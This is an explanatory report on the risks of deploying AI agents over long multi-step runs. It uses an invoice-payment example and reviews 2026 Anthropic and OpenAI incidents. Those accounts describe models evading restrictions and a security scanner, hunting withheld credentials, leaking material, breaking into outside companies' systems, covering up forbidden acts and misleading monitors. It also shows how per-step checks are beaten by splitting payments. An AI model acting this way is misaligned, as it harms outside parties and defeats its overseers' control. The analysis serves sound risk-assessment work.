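# Deciding Whether to Deploy Autonomous AI Agents When Their Multi-Step Risks Have Not Been Measured

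## What is decided when an agent is given a task

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, with little or no human input between actions. It is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Its tools may include a web browser, a code editor, a database or a bank's payment page. Companies and governments now give agents work that runs for hours or days, and each time someone has to judge whether the agent is safe enough for the job. Most safety tests are of little help because they score single answers, single actions or short simulations, while an agent can do its worst damage through a long series of actions that each look harmless. Organisations usually have to decide whether to deploy an agent before anyone has measured this risk.

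### Steps, runs and trajectories

When someone asks a chatbot a question, they get an answer and decide what to do with it. An agent instead works in a loop. The model picks an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to pick the next action. A *step* is one action and its result. A *run* is one attempt at a task from start to finish, and its *trajectory* is the whole sequence of steps. A *harmful run* is one that ends in damage the organisation would not have accepted, even if no single step looked wrong.

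In this invented example, a company hands its invoices to an agent, which checks them, updates suppliers' bank details when they change, and makes the payments. The agent does 2,000 runs a month, each with 40 steps, and saves the company $30,000 a month. An ordinary harmful run, such as one that pays a bill twice, costs $2,000 to fix. The worst harmful run permanently loses $5 million.

Suppose an agent receives an email asking for a supplier to be paid into a new account. The agent reads the email, changes the supplier's bank record, and pays an approved invoice to the account on record. Each step is ordinary, since suppliers do change banks, but if the email is forged, the three steps together send the money to a thief. A reviewer who saw only the payment would find it correct, because it went to the account on record.

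A good answer therefore tells an evaluator less about an agent than about a chatbot. El Filali and Bedar (2026) write in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that "a single correct output, more than ever, proves nothing." They say that testing a model means checking whether its output is correct, while testing an agent means checking whether the system behaved correctly over time, under uncertainty and within its constraints. An agent that fails occasionally may be unacceptable even if its average performance looks strong.

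Published data show noticeable variation between runs of the same task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the nonprofit evaluator tracks what agents can do, describes six independent runs of every task. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. On the rest, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, with the same tools.

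### What agents could do by the end of 2026

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, lists tasks that would fit many office jobs: filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising a calendar, and installing and testing software. OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes per task.

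How the agent reaches the software matters as much as the score. Until recently, a company had to build a connection between the model and each program it was to use. These connections were slow and expensive to build, but they also limited what an agent could do. Astra works through the screen, as an employee would, and *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) describes the result as a shift from prompting AI to supervising it. An agent that can operate a browser needs only a password to make payments, which previously would have required a connection to the payment system.

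Measuring what such agents can do over long tasks has become difficult. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, timed on human experts, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed with a given reliability, such as 50% or 80%. The time horizon measures difficulty, but people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It does not report a 99% horizon, because that would require many more tasks, and very short ones. An accounts department would want at least 99% reliability before letting an agent pay suppliers. METR also notes that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported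 that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Models do worse on real work than their benchmark results suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although two of them, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and the successor to OpenAI's September model, lead Epoch's own capability index. A high rank on such an index is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do a particular job, and even weaker evidence of what happens when the job goes wrong.

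### What the organisation can vary

Deciding whether to deploy an agent involves several choices, and an organisation can make most of them separately.

The first decision is what task to give the agent. The invoice company could let the agent check invoices and draft payments, and have a clerk make the payments. It could give the agent only small invoices, or only invoices from suppliers it has paid before. People often confuse the task with the agent's permissions. The task is what the agent is instructed to do, and the permissions are what its accounts and passwords allow it to do. If the agent can read the supplier register but not edit it, a forged email cannot lead it to change a bank record there.

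Another decision is what a person will check, and when. A person might approve every payment, approve only changes to bank details, or check nothing until the end of the month. These arrangements take different amounts of staff time and catch different mistakes.

The organisation also chooses what evidence to demand, and it can easily make that choice by default. A *release criterion* is a condition, written down beforehand, that the agent must meet before it gets a task or more freedom. A *gate* is the point at which someone checks the criteria and decides whether to proceed. El Filali and Bedar distinguish two kinds of work that inform the decision at a gate. Risk assessment sets out in advance the possible harms, how likely and severe they are, and which of them the organisation will not accept. Evaluation then tests whether the anticipated failures occur, how often, and under what conditions.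 Without evaluation, they write, risk "remains largely declarative and symbolic". They also tie the results to particular decisions, such as approving a deployment, widening its scope, granting more autonomy, or ordering a *rollback*, which means returning to an earlier model, permission or state after a problem.

Who decides matters because the gains and losses often fall on different people. The head of accounts gets the credit for the $30,000 monthly gain, but the whole company would bear the $5 million loss, perhaps along with a supplier who never agreed to the risk.

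What the organisation can undo may be the most important setting. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing whether agents recognise risk while they act, lists factors that make an action dangerous, including how harmful the direct result is, how many people or things the action touches, how much else depends on the affected part, whether anyone can intercept the action before it takes effect, and whether anyone can restore what it changed. An organisation can do a good deal about the last two. A one-day hold on payments to new accounts doesn't make the agent any harder to deceive, but it gives a clerk time to ring the supplier. A rollback can restore last week's permissions and model, but it can't recover money that has left the bank.

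These settings can offset one another. Limited evidence may be enough for a narrow task with small, reversible payments, but far from enough for the full job. This is the appeal of *staged deployment*, in which an organisation expands the agent's users, tasks or freedom in steps, with a check before each step and a way to reverse it.

### Release, internal use and adoption

The word "deployment" covers three decisions, and much confusion comes from treating approval of one as approval of the others. Two kinds of organisation make these decisions. A *developer* trains the model, and an *adopter* is a company or public body that uses an agent built on someone else's model.

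*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes deployment from the developer's side, as releasing AI systems as models, applications or services. The developer can release gradually, restrict access to chosen users, or keep the model on its own servers. Under the risk-management standards the paper reviews, the developer should reassess the risk after adding safeguards, and if the risk is still unacceptable, it should add more, halt, or recall the model. But a developer deciding on release has to consider millions of unknown uses. In practice, the paper finds, developers concentrate on a similar set of dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, and rely on thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Their assessments are unlikely to cover a harm such as a redirected supplier payment.

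*Internal deployment*, a developer's use of its own model inside the company, often happens before any public release. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the most advanced systems often go to work this way first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make these decisions than about releases. Some of the researchers they cite suspect that formal governance of internal use may be largely absent. If so, a careful release process can begin after the model has already spent weeks with access to the developer's code and computers. (Two laboratories learned in 2026 how much a release check can miss.)

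The adopter's decision is narrower, because it concerns one task with particular tools, data, staff and suppliers. Nobody upstream has tested that combination, and the adopter can't count on finding out much about the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agent products, starts from the observation that even basic questions lack clear answers, such as which domains agents work in and how they are developed.

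A developer may support the release of a system with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case covers only that use. An argument that a model will not help build a weapon can be sound and still have no bearing on whether the model should be given the password to a company's bank account.

### The four levels of harm

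Harm can arise at four levels, and each takes in more of the world than the one before.

| Level | What it takes in | A harm in the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Step | One action and its result | The agent types the wrong amount |
| Trajectory | All the steps of one run | A forged email leads to a new bank record, then to a payment that matches it |
| Whole system | The agent with its tools, its procedures and the people around it | A clerk who approves hundreds of payments a day stops reading them |
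| Many agents | Several agents that act on one another's output | A wrong supplier record passes to the agents that order goods and forecast cash |

A test also has a level, called its *level of measurement*, which is whatever it scores, from a single step up to many agents together. Tests mostly score the lower levels, but the serious harms tend to arise at the higher ones.

Part of the reason is that safety testing began with chatbots, when testers mainly sent the model an unsafe request and checked whether it refused. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) describes the shift from those tests to ones that run an agent in a working software environment and check the full record of the run against rules written for each task. *Safactory* (2026) ranks testing methods in five levels and places the older ones, question-and-answer tests and adversarial attacks, in the lowest two. Both rely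 on single exchanges, but many critical failures emerge only over many steps of tool use. Testing whole runs is an improvement, but human experts usually choose the risks and scenarios in advance, so a sequence that nobody thought of is likely to go untested.

Low-level scores can make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it is. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for agents, notes that an agent may refuse a request for the wrong reason, try something dangerous that a safeguard blocks, or make tool calls that look suspicious but hurt nobody. The blocked attempt should worry an adopter most, because the outcome looks safe and another company may not have the same safeguard. *AgentCanary* therefore scores the safety of the outcome separately from the agent's awareness of the danger and from its usefulness.

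The result also depends on when in the run the tester checks, because an agent could pass an early check and fail a later one. In one *AURA-Eval* scenario, an agent switches off household devices. The test first checks whether the agent recognises that some devices are unsafe to switch off. Just before the agent acts, the test checks whether it uses the list it has retrieved to leave the refrigerator and the security camera on.

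Step-level tests are still useful. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends them for finding faults and for checking rules that must hold at every step, such as never leaking a password. For release decisions in high-risk fields, it favors trajectory-level measures, because harm in those fields typically arises over a whole episode. It warns that agents on long tasks can "appear safe on averages while still exhibiting rare but catastrophic chains" (the invoice agent's $5 million run would be one), so it recommends that evaluators report both kinds of measure.

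Some harm emerges only across multiple runs. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many controls on model behaviour are tested in short interactions, while the most severe risks build up gradually. They cite a case involving a chatbot rather than an agent. After a 16-year-old died by suicide in April 2025, conversation records showed that ChatGPT had given harmful advice over months and across many separate chats. A test that scored one conversation at a time could have missed most of that pattern.

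The gap widens again with several agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists collusion, cascading failures and information leaks between agents as harms that tests of single agents cannot predict. Evaluators therefore have to follow the joint trajectory, which consists of every agent's actions and the messages between them. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes doing this by recording which agent did what and measuring the rate of unsafe actions across the whole group.

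*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents as they will run in real use and letting them interact over many rounds in a controlled environment, because these failures take time to emerge and spread. That is sound advice for a company that owns all the agents, but the invoice company owns only one. If its suppliers start sending their bills through their own agents, it has no obvious way to include those agents in a test.

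## Two laboratories whose release checks missed later failures

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each tested a new agent, deployed it internally, and then saw it do things the tests had not revealed. Both published accounts of what they had checked and what went wrong. Anthropic later found another group of failures that had happened during testing.

### Anthropic's 24-hour check

Anthropic used to let its staff work with a new model as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready. Early versions could therefore go straight into coding tools where they acted with little human approval. Early signs in the training of Claude Mythos Preview pointed to a large jump in ability, and the company was worried enough to add a check before wider internal use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on the model's abilities and safety tests published on 7 April, describes the procedure.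 For 24 hours, only a small group could use the first deployable version, and the company kept it out of the internal tools in which it could act as an agent, to gain assurance that it would not damage internal systems.

A team of specialists in security, alignment (how far a model's conduct matches what its developers intend) and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. In one, another model played out invented scenarios with Mythos Preview, and the team then repeated the assessment while suppressing Mythos Preview's internal signs of recognising a test. Others measured whether the model could evade safeguards, whether it deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities, and how much it could reason without writing its reasoning down. Security staff tried to get it to steal cryptographic keys or its own weights,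 the numbers that make up a trained model. The assessment closest to real work replayed a week of prompts that employees had given to coding agents.

The team found no evidence that the model was pursuing goals of its own and recommended going ahead. Even under pressure, the model had refused to help steal the keys or the weights. Two warning signs were that it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes claimed to have done work it had not done. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation and lifted the block, and internal use began on 24 February.

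A few dozen significant incidents followed. When a researcher asked one early version to stop a single evaluation job, it shut down every other user's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another early version posted internal technical material on a public page against the wishes of the employee it was working for. Others searched for credentials that staff had deliberately withheld, and in several cases obtained them. In rare cases, the model did something it appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. Nearly all the incidents, including all the most severe ones, involved early versions.

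After a long investigation, Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to complete its assigned tasks by means nobody wanted. It found no hidden goal behind the incidents. The main finding from the 24-hour check therefore still stands, but it concerned hidden goals, and the incidents came from the model pursuing its tasks too aggressively.

Anthropic also ran an automated monitor over records of internal use after the fact, which gives some idea of how often such things happened.

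| Behaviour, mostly in earlier versions | How often the monitor found it |
|---|---|
| Trying to get round a restriction to finish a task | Under 0.01% of completions |
| Starting another agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Under 0.01% of completions |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour | Under 0.0002% of completions |
| Putting confidential material on pages that outsiders could open | Under 0.0002% of completions |
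| Clear attempts at a cover-up | Under one in a million coding transcripts |

These rates look tiny partly because they are measured per completion. A completion is one output of the model, or roughly one step, and agents take many steps. The invoice agent takes 80,000 a month, so if it tried to get round a restriction in 0.01% of them, it would do so eight times a month. The rates also include only what the monitor detected, and Anthropic warns that the rate of cover-ups may be higher in other kinds of work.

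In a later review, Anthropic concluded that the check had not tested the model hard enough in long agent runs, the setting that worried the company most. Its automated auditor could not easily simulate realistic long sessions, and the team would have needed many of them because many of the worst behaviours are rare. The small group with access to the model also gave it a much narrower range of work than the whole company later did. With only a day available, testers concentrated on the most blatant failures.

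More time would have helped with the last of these problems and probably with the first. It would have added little variety, because variety comes from letting more people use the model, which the gate existed to prevent. A small pilot with outside partners had the same weakness. It produced no reports of serious incidents, but it could easily have missed behaviour this rare.

Anthropic changed the model's training several times in response to the incidents and added tests for this behaviour. It has not seen the final version do anything as severe, although that version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake. The company judged the 24-hour check worth repeating, with rehearsals beforehand and more tests inside the software that agents actually use. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had a separate section on the review before internal deployment. Anthropic also urged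 the outside organisations with access to Mythos Preview not to use it where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse.

### Better behaved, and a greater risk

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model on essentially every measure it had, and also as probably the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. The two descriptions are compatible. On every test of the model's inclinations (what it chooses to do when it could do otherwise), all the versions in use looked safer than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Deception-related behaviour, for example, fell by more than half.

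Anthropic compares Mythos Preview to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up harder climbs. A more capable model can do more damage when it does act badly, especially if it is good at breaking into computers. It often chooses methods that the average user finds hard to follow, so casual supervision catches less. Because it is usually reliable, people also give it more freedom and watch it less closely. Anthropic's staff did this with Mythos Preview, which they came to use broadly, often with more permissions and less frequent human involvement than earlier models.

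The invoice company could make the same mistake. Its expected loss is the number of runs, multiplied by the chance that a run is harmful, multiplied by the average cost of a harmful run. Suppose a new model halves the chance of harm, and the head of accounts responds by tripling the number of runs and raising the payment limit, which doubles the average cost. The expected loss is then 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 3 times what it was. The company would miss this increase if its release criterion only required the new model to score better than the old one.

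Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which accompanied the system card, put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks with this model, but said the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

### OpenAI's pause

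An OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. A few staff used the model under monitoring. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that these staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed. Earlier models had generally stopped and gone back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but this one often kept trying.

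In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the contest's rules required entrants to post to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest rules, spent an hour finding a way around the block on outside access, and published its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting submissions cite it. The leaked idea happened to be harmless and useful, but OpenAI would have had no better chance of recalling a leaked customer list.

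In another run, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the first attempt, the model found a way past it and wrote in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing so. Anyone reading the whole record could have seen the intention, but the scanner checked one action at a time. OpenAI concluded that safety controls also have to assess what outcome a sequence of actions is working toward.

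OpenAI paused internal access and turned the failures it had observed into new tests. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long runs, after finding that its models got worse at this as runs grew longer. It built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

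Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and that it judged all the missed ones low-severity. It then restored limited access, and by 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

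This evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI published no detection rates and did not say how many situations it replayed or how many harmful actions the safeguards caught or missed. It also notes that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour, because the model's choices vary between runs and staff could not rebuild the environment exactly. If the model behaves well in a replay, the new training may have worked, or the model may have chosen differently by chance. To distinguish between these explanations, OpenAI would have had to replay each situation many times, both with and without the changes. Since the situations came from failures it already knew about, the exercise could provide little evidence about new ones.

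The severity ratings also need careful interpretation. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on its machine. It did little harm because it timed out before it ran, but on a machine that responded faster it could have destroyed someone's work.

One day after the post, OpenAI disclosed a larger failure, which Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) treats as a separate incident. During cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool alerted staff to odd activity on 27 June, and they traced it to one of these tests, but the on-call team advised that nobody needed to stop the run. After an outage in early July, the company took a compromised service offline,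 fixed what it had found, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were on the open internet the next day. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July or connect it with Hugging Face until 20 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. In June, it already had the close monitoring and the ability to pause that its July post recommended, but the on-call team decided not to pause the run.

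Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had stopped training for two weeks, the first time it had paused parts of its AI development over safety. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, then unreleased, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its written policy required a pause at that level. In the earlier case of the long-running model, by contrast, the company had stopped only after seeing the failures.

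### Tests that reached real companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), dated 9 September, gives the fullest account.

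All four incidents happened during the kind of cybersecurity test that Anthropic regularly runs before a release. The model's task was to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve secret information. The instructions said it had no internet access, but the outside firm that built the tests had left a connection open by mistake. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that protect released products. The incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

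Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task. Anthropic was most worried by a case in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all probably belonging to security firms that scan new packages. The model used what it gained from one of these systems to enter that firm's live database.

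The Mythos 5 run, which lasted almost 1,900 actions, shows how much a short test can miss. The model reached the real internet at about action 30 and settled on its plan between actions 60 and 69, but it did not publish a package that outside systems installed until about action 1,400. A tester who stopped the run after 1,000 actions would have seen a lot of suspicious preparation but no malicious package.

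In July, Anthropic said these incidents looked more like operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as part of the simulation. By September, it thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the history of the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly done so about 1% of the time during the actual run. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also found recklessness, a willingness to continue even when doing so could cause harm.

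Another experiment suggests that an instruction can lose its effect over a long run. The researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder to leave alone any system that the task did not name. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one more turn since the reminder, and in 40% when it had taken three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. An organisation that gives an agent its rules only once, at the start of a day's work, has reason to worry about this decline, although the experiment covered only a few points in unusual runs.

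Anthropic says its pre-release testing did not predict the incidents. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a real system with signs of a simulation and had no permitted solution. An outside evaluation by METR (2026) before Mythos 5's June release did not fill this gap. METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks to estimate the model's capabilities, and a capability test doesn't show what a model will do when the honest course is to give up.

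Anthropic has since added such an exercise to its tests. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The lower rate is still high, and it is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, could therefore explain some of the behaviour.

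In Anthropic's trials, new monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught these behaviours. Another new kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor too.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the supplier that built all the tests, and treats the incidents as a single supply-chain problem rather than four separate model failures. Anthropic agrees that a properly closed environment would have prevented them, and it now sets requirements for such suppliers. But the open connection explains only how the models got out of the test environment, and a fifth case makes it harder to blame the supplier for what they did next. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*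 (2026) covers tests of Mythos 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had deliberately switched on internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they recognise the test.

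The behaviour may be less likely for an ordinary adopter than these numbers suggest. Anthropic considers it unlikely to arise when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, and its released products have safeguards that these tests lacked. This is the developer's own judgement, and there is no independent one yet. Anthropic has given METR wide access to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, but METR had published no findings on them by early December. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's view of the August risk report, based on that document alone. METR researchers and a colleague from the research group Redwood did publish an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack after six days at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*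 (2026).

### Did limited deployment work, or did the gate fail?

OpenAI draws a favourable lesson from its own case, because limited access and monitoring allowed it to find the failures, pause, and repair the model before more people used it. Similarly, internal use of Mythos Preview led to changes in training before the final version reached outside partners. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and both cases support this.

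But Anthropic had introduced its gate to gain assurance that the model would not damage internal systems, and by that standard the gate failed, because the model then damaged them. Anthropic writes that it was not aware of the level of risk when it first deployed the early versions, and that such a surprise "sets a concerning precedent". It had seen loosely similar behaviour during training but could not tell how that would carry over to real use.

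On this evidence, the release checks failed, and limited deployment made up for much of that failure because most of the damage was small or repairable and people were looking for it. Neither condition held in the cybersecurity tests. The victims were outside companies that had not consented. Everyone believed the environment was closed, so nobody was watching for an escape, and the January incident went unnoticed until August.

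An adopter that plans to learn from early use therefore has to decide which failures it can tolerate. The invoice company can let its agent pay a few bills twice and correct the procedure afterwards, but it can't treat a $5 million loss that way. It needs to have the one-day hold on payments to new accounts in place before the first run, whatever the test results.

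## How harm builds up over many steps

The failures at Anthropic and OpenAI arose during long runs, which add risk in several ways. Small errors accumulate, permitted actions can combine into a result that nobody would have permitted, and an agent can lose track of the rules it started with. When several agents work together, one can build on another's mistake. A test that reveals one of these problems can easily miss the others.

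### Small errors add up

Suppose each step goes wrong with probability p, independently of the other steps. The chance that all n steps go right is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 0.1% for the invoice agent, the formula gives 1 − 0.999^40 = 3.9% over 40 steps, or about 78 of the month's 2,000 runs. If each of those became an ordinary harmful run, the company would spend $156,000 a month on repairs to save $30,000.

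Agents also correct some of their own errors. If the invoice agent corrects 90% of them before the run ends, the rate of lasting errors drops to 0.01% per step. About 0.4% of runs, or 8 a month, then contain a lasting error, and the repair bill falls to $16,000. Whether the agent makes or loses money depends on this correction rate, and published rates are below 90%. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents working on computers and websites. The agents corrected 54.8% of the errors in computer-use tasks, which ranged from browsing to editing spreadsheets, and 32.8% in a separate set of web tasks.

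| Share of errors corrected within the run | Runs left with an error | Number a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 78 |
| 32.8% (web tasks) | 2.7% | 53 |
| 54.8% (computer-use tasks) | 1.8% | 36 |
| 90% (the assumption above) | 0.4% | 8 |

Current agents may do better, since the study covers older models and the newer of its two Claude models recovered from errors more often (65.9% against 45.6%). Fixing only some errors seems to help little, though. Agents that fixed all their errors completed 60% of their tasks, while those that fixed only some completed 18%, no better than those that fixed none.

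Assuming that errors are independent can make estimates of harm too high or too low. At 0.1% per step, the invoice agent makes about 80 errors a month. If they come in groups of ten, because misreading a supplier's name at the start makes every later step wrong, they affect only 8 runs, but each one badly. One error can also make others more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) attributes part of the decline in performance on long tasks to models reading their own earlier mistakes, and finds that telling them to check their work does not fully fix the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain some of that gap.

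Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much recovery matters. At each step, an agent working correctly has a 3% chance of picking up a false belief, and an agent with a false belief has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, the agent has roughly a 10% chance of completing 100 steps without permanent failure. If an agent with a false belief also has a 25% chance of correcting it at each step, that chance rises to about 60%.

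The same researchers had an AI model read the full records of 95 failed runs to find where each went wrong. The first mistake typically appeared about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. When agents did respond, they usually changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the problem came back in another form. Returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have fixed only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the plan or the instructions were at fault, so the agent would have repeated the mistake.

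Recovery can also come too late. The agents that Duan and colleagues studied typically took two or three steps to correct an error, so an error made one step before a payment may be impossible to correct by the time the agent notices it. Attempts at recovery can also cause harm. If a bank makes a payment but the confirmation is lost, the agent may try again and pay twice. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In another, adding a unique key to each request, which lets the receiving system recognise a repeat, cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

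### Whether the failure rate stays the same

The formula also treats p as constant throughout the run. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by Toby Ord, proposed a similar model for METR's data on how often agents complete tasks of different lengths. In this model, an agent faces a constant chance of failure for every minute the task would take a human, so its success rate would halve each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. Tasks it completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time.

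In February 2026, Ord gave up this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted curves that allowed the failure rate to rise or fall, and for every model the rate fell as the task went on. Ord also warned anyone who needs high reliability that two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 on how long a task an agent can complete with 99% reliability.

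*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such curves cannot show that the failure rate falls within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant 50% chance of failure every hour, and the other half a constant 10%. In the first hour, 30% of tasks fail. Of the tasks still running, 24% fail in the second hour and 19% in the third, because the hard tasks fail sooner and leave a larger share of easy ones.

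Zhao then used METR's repeated runs of the same tasks, which contain information that the curves don't. The runs showed no sign of a falling rate and some signs of a rising one in the strongest models. This result holds only if the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one, so Zhao tested this assumption separately with chains of simple calculations. A small open model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. A second model showed a larger drop at greater lengths. In both models, the longer input accounted for the largest part of the effect.

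Two small models did these calculations, which are very different from office work with tools. Still, the results give the invoice company a reason not to put a value of p measured on short trial tasks into the formula. A step-level test can estimate p, but only whole runs with realistic length and paperwork show whether p rises and how many errors the agent repairs. Whether a wrong payment can be recalled depends on the bank and the accounts staff, so the company has to test that in the whole system.

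### Permitted steps, forbidden result

A run can also do harm without any of the errors that p measures. Suppose the invoice agent may pay up to $10,000 without a clerk's approval, and the company owes a supplier $27,000. The payment page rejects the full amount, so the agent makes three payments of $9,000. Each payment is within the limit, but the agent has now paid $27,000 without the approval that the limit was meant to require.

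No limit on single payments can prevent this without also blocking harmless ones. A check that looks at one action at a time and keeps no memory allows every sequence of individually allowed actions. Suppose the company wants to keep total payments over three steps to at most $10,000. A single $9,000 payment is within that total, so the check has to allow it, but it will then also allow three of them, which total $27,000. The company could cut the limit to $3,333 per payment, or to $250 to cover all 40 steps, but the clerk would then have to approve most ordinary invoices. This kind of check also can't enforce the order of steps. It allows both phoning a supplier and paying it, but the call protects the company only if it comes first.

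Checks on each step work if they account for enough of what has already happened. *ToolGate* (2026), a system for verifying agents' tool use, uses a proof by induction to show that a rule holds throughout a run if it holds at the start and every permitted step preserves it. For the invoice company, the check would have to read the total already paid to the supplier that day and refuse any payment that would take the total over the limit. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, applies the idea to the whole history of a run, permitting an action only if the actions so far, plus the new one, form the beginning of an allowed sequence.

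Both methods need someone to write the right rule, which may depend on a quantity that nobody calculates. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives the example of a loan application whose stated income, amount and debt ratio each pass their own test, but whose combined credit risk is high enough to need a human decision. A running total also has to track the same supplier across separate sessions, so it will be wrong if the supplier appears in the register under two names.

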